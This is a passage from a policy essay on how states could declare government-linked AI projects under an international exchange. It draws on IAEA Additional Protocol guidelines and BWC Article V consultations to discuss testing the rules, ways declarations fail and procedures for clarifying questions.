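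The state link depends on what the government gets in return. At $2 an hour, the chip time was worth about $36 million, which is below the $100 million limit but probably well over 5% of the model's cost. The government also provided it on terms that other companies could not get. The clause counts these as one lesser link, not two, because the government made only one decision. If the agreement specifies a model for ministries to use, it is a contract to develop a model for the state, and Sarvam needs a full entry once it passes the scale test. If the agreement only supports Sarvam's own product, a short entry is enough.

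### How to tell whether the rule is good

Two governments can test the draft before they sign it. Each could give the same ten project files to one of its own officials and ask which projects to declare. The officials would work without conferring, and the governments would compare their answers. Agreement on eight projects is less impressive than it sounds, because two people who each declared half the projects at random would agree on about five. The disagreements are more useful, because each one shows which words need a definition or an example.

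The IAEA's first guidelines for nuclear research declarations, in 1997, mostly repeated the protocol's language. States had trouble applying that language, so the agency collected their comments on each article, added new examples and met national officials in London before finishing the revised version in 2004. An AI exchange could avoid some of that delay by attaching worked cases such as Sarvam and Isambard-AI to the first form.

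A list also has to be short enough to read. An analyst could read a few dozen entries in a day or two and would easily notice the next year's changes. If a trial produces several hundred entries, the drafter has probably counted grants or software contracts as projects.

Each government can check whether the clause misses an alarming project by asking its intelligence analysts which of the rival's sites and laboratories worry them most, then applying the clause to each. If the clause would not cover one of them, the negotiators can bring up a hypothetical project with the same features, without revealing what they know about the real one. This works only for projects the analysts have already noticed or can imagine.

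Finally, a drafter can test the rule by changing the paperwork in a file but not the facts. A ministry's laboratory might become a foundation whose board the minister appoints, or a €1 billion grant might become a €1 billion purchase of computing time before the site exists. Neither change should affect whether the state declares the project. The answer should change only when the government gains or loses something real, such as the right to decide who uses the chips.

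### How it can fail, and what to do about it

A government may try to get a project off the list by moving it to a private subsidiary. The definition of "state" covers companies the government controls, but the government could sell the subsidiary to a friendly investor and keep its influence. Under the IAEA guidelines, a state reports a research project one last time after it ends. For AI, the best remedy is to require that final entry to say who took over the staff, the model's weights and the computers. If a company took over all three, readers would know where to look for the successor.

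Splitting a training run is harder to stop. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, deliberately makes the worst-case assumption that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres with little loss of efficiency. If so, a ministry could divide a run among rented data centres in four countries, and no host would see a run above the threshold. The draft puts the duty to declare on the state that pays, because its ministry is the only participant certain to know the run's total size.

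Computing providers could help catch a ministry that lied. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a system in which developers notify their government before a large training run, and the provider checks that they have done so before giving them access. To catch runs split to stay under the threshold, providers would have to report customers whose use was well below it, perhaps from 10^24 FLOP, and governments would have to compare the reports. The board also warns that developers can rent from data centres in other jurisdictions, so the system would miss runs in any host country that didn't take part.

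A state can complete the form with an umbrella entry that is too broad to be useful. "The ministry supports advanced AI for national development" could describe a frontier laboratory or a training course for civil servants. The nuclear guidelines limit this by breaking a "general description" into parts: a title and project number, the state's connection, who does which work, what the work is for and how far it has got. An AI form should likewise require an answer to every question, even if the answer is "none", because a false "none" is easier to challenge than a vague paragraph.

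Exclusions tend to grow because each one makes the next easier to justify. If a state had eight full entries and one existence-only entry in the first year, but four full and four existence-only entries three years later, its rival would want to know whether the state had started new secret projects or hidden old ones. A project should therefore keep its reference number when it becomes secret. Each exclusion should also lapse after a year unless a minister signs it again. That will stop officials from renewing exclusions out of habit, though it will not stop a determined government.

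A declaration can also fail because nobody updates it. Under the IAEA guidelines, if a state's update does not mention an earlier entry, the agency assumes that the entry is still valid. AI entries go out of date too quickly for that assumption. If a state has not confirmed an entry, the parties should mark it "not updated". They should also let states send corrections at any time, as the nuclear system does.

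### Asking questions about a list

Some entries will be unclear even if the form is good. The IAEA deals with this through Article 2.c of the Additional Protocol, which requires a state to provide "amplifications or clarifications" of anything it has declared if the agency asks and the request is relevant to safeguards. The agency sends a dated request with its own reference number, identifies the entry and says how urgent the request is. The state's reply counts as a new declaration and refers back to the old one, so the correction becomes part of the record.

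The IAEA uses Article 2.c routinely and hopes it will settle some questions without a visit. Because these requests are ordinary, a state can answer one without seeming to admit anything. But the protocol sets no deadline, and the article covers only information the state has already provided, so it would not let a government ask about a data centre missing from the list.

Article 2.b(ii) partly fills that gap. If the agency suspects that a place outside a declared nuclear site is connected with the site, it can name the place and ask what happens there. In the guidelines' example, the agency asks the invented country Ruritania about buildings on a road near one of its nuclear sites. Ruritania replies about five weeks later that one is a privately owned machine tool factory and two are railway warehouses. A question about an unlisted data centre could take the same form, and the answer might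 be just as ordinary.

Formal consultation under Article V of the Biological Weapons Convention is slower and far more public. UNIDIR's *The Past, Present and Future of BWC Article V Consultations* (2022) explains that in 1991 the convention's members added a timetable to the duty to consult, with an informal meeting within 30 days of a request, to arrange the procedure, and a formal meeting within 60 days. They have held only two formal meetings, according to the UNOG Library, the UN library in Geneva.

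Cuba asked for the first in 1997, accusing the United States of releasing a crop pest over Cuban territory. Each side had 30 minutes to present its case, and 13 members later sent written comments. After six months, the final report said that the technical complexity and the passage of time had made a definite conclusion impossible. UNIDIR considers the process a procedural success, because both governments had a hearing and Cuba did not take the matter further. Outsiders learned little because, as Think Global Health points out, the report left out the statements and evidence.

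Russia asked for the second meeting in June 2022, alleging that the United States was supporting biological weapons laboratories in Ukraine. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, Russia had already questioned the United States directly and dismissed the reply as not "substantive". The members kept to the timetable, and 89 of them took part (listed in BWC States Parties, 2022), but they reached no consensus. SIPRI (2023) later concluded that the episode had exposed serious inadequacies in the procedure.

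The accusations also came up in the convention's other business. Sundelson found from recordings and transcripts that delegates at the review conference at the end of that year spent more than three hours discussing Russia's false allegations. A rival could misuse questions about AI in the same way, by demanding answers about dozens of invented projects and then publicising every refusal.

An AI exchange should therefore start with something close to Article 2.c. The draft's 30-day deadline gives a ministry time to consult a company, but questions about an ongoing incident should get a first reply within two days. A limit of perhaps ten questions a year, not counting those about incidents, would make harassment harder. Each question should cite either an entry or a particular site and a reason for asking about it, such as a new power line. If the reply is unsatisfactory, the two governments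 could send technical experts to a private meeting within another 30 days, and raise the matter in public only after that.

For example, Tavland's sheet for the Orvik centre names universities and the weather service as the centre's other users. Norland could ask how much of the computing each one uses. If Tavland answered, the figures would become part of the entry. Norland could not be sure they were true, but it could compare them with the universities' published research and next year's list. If Tavland refused, Norland would have reason to distrust that part of the list.
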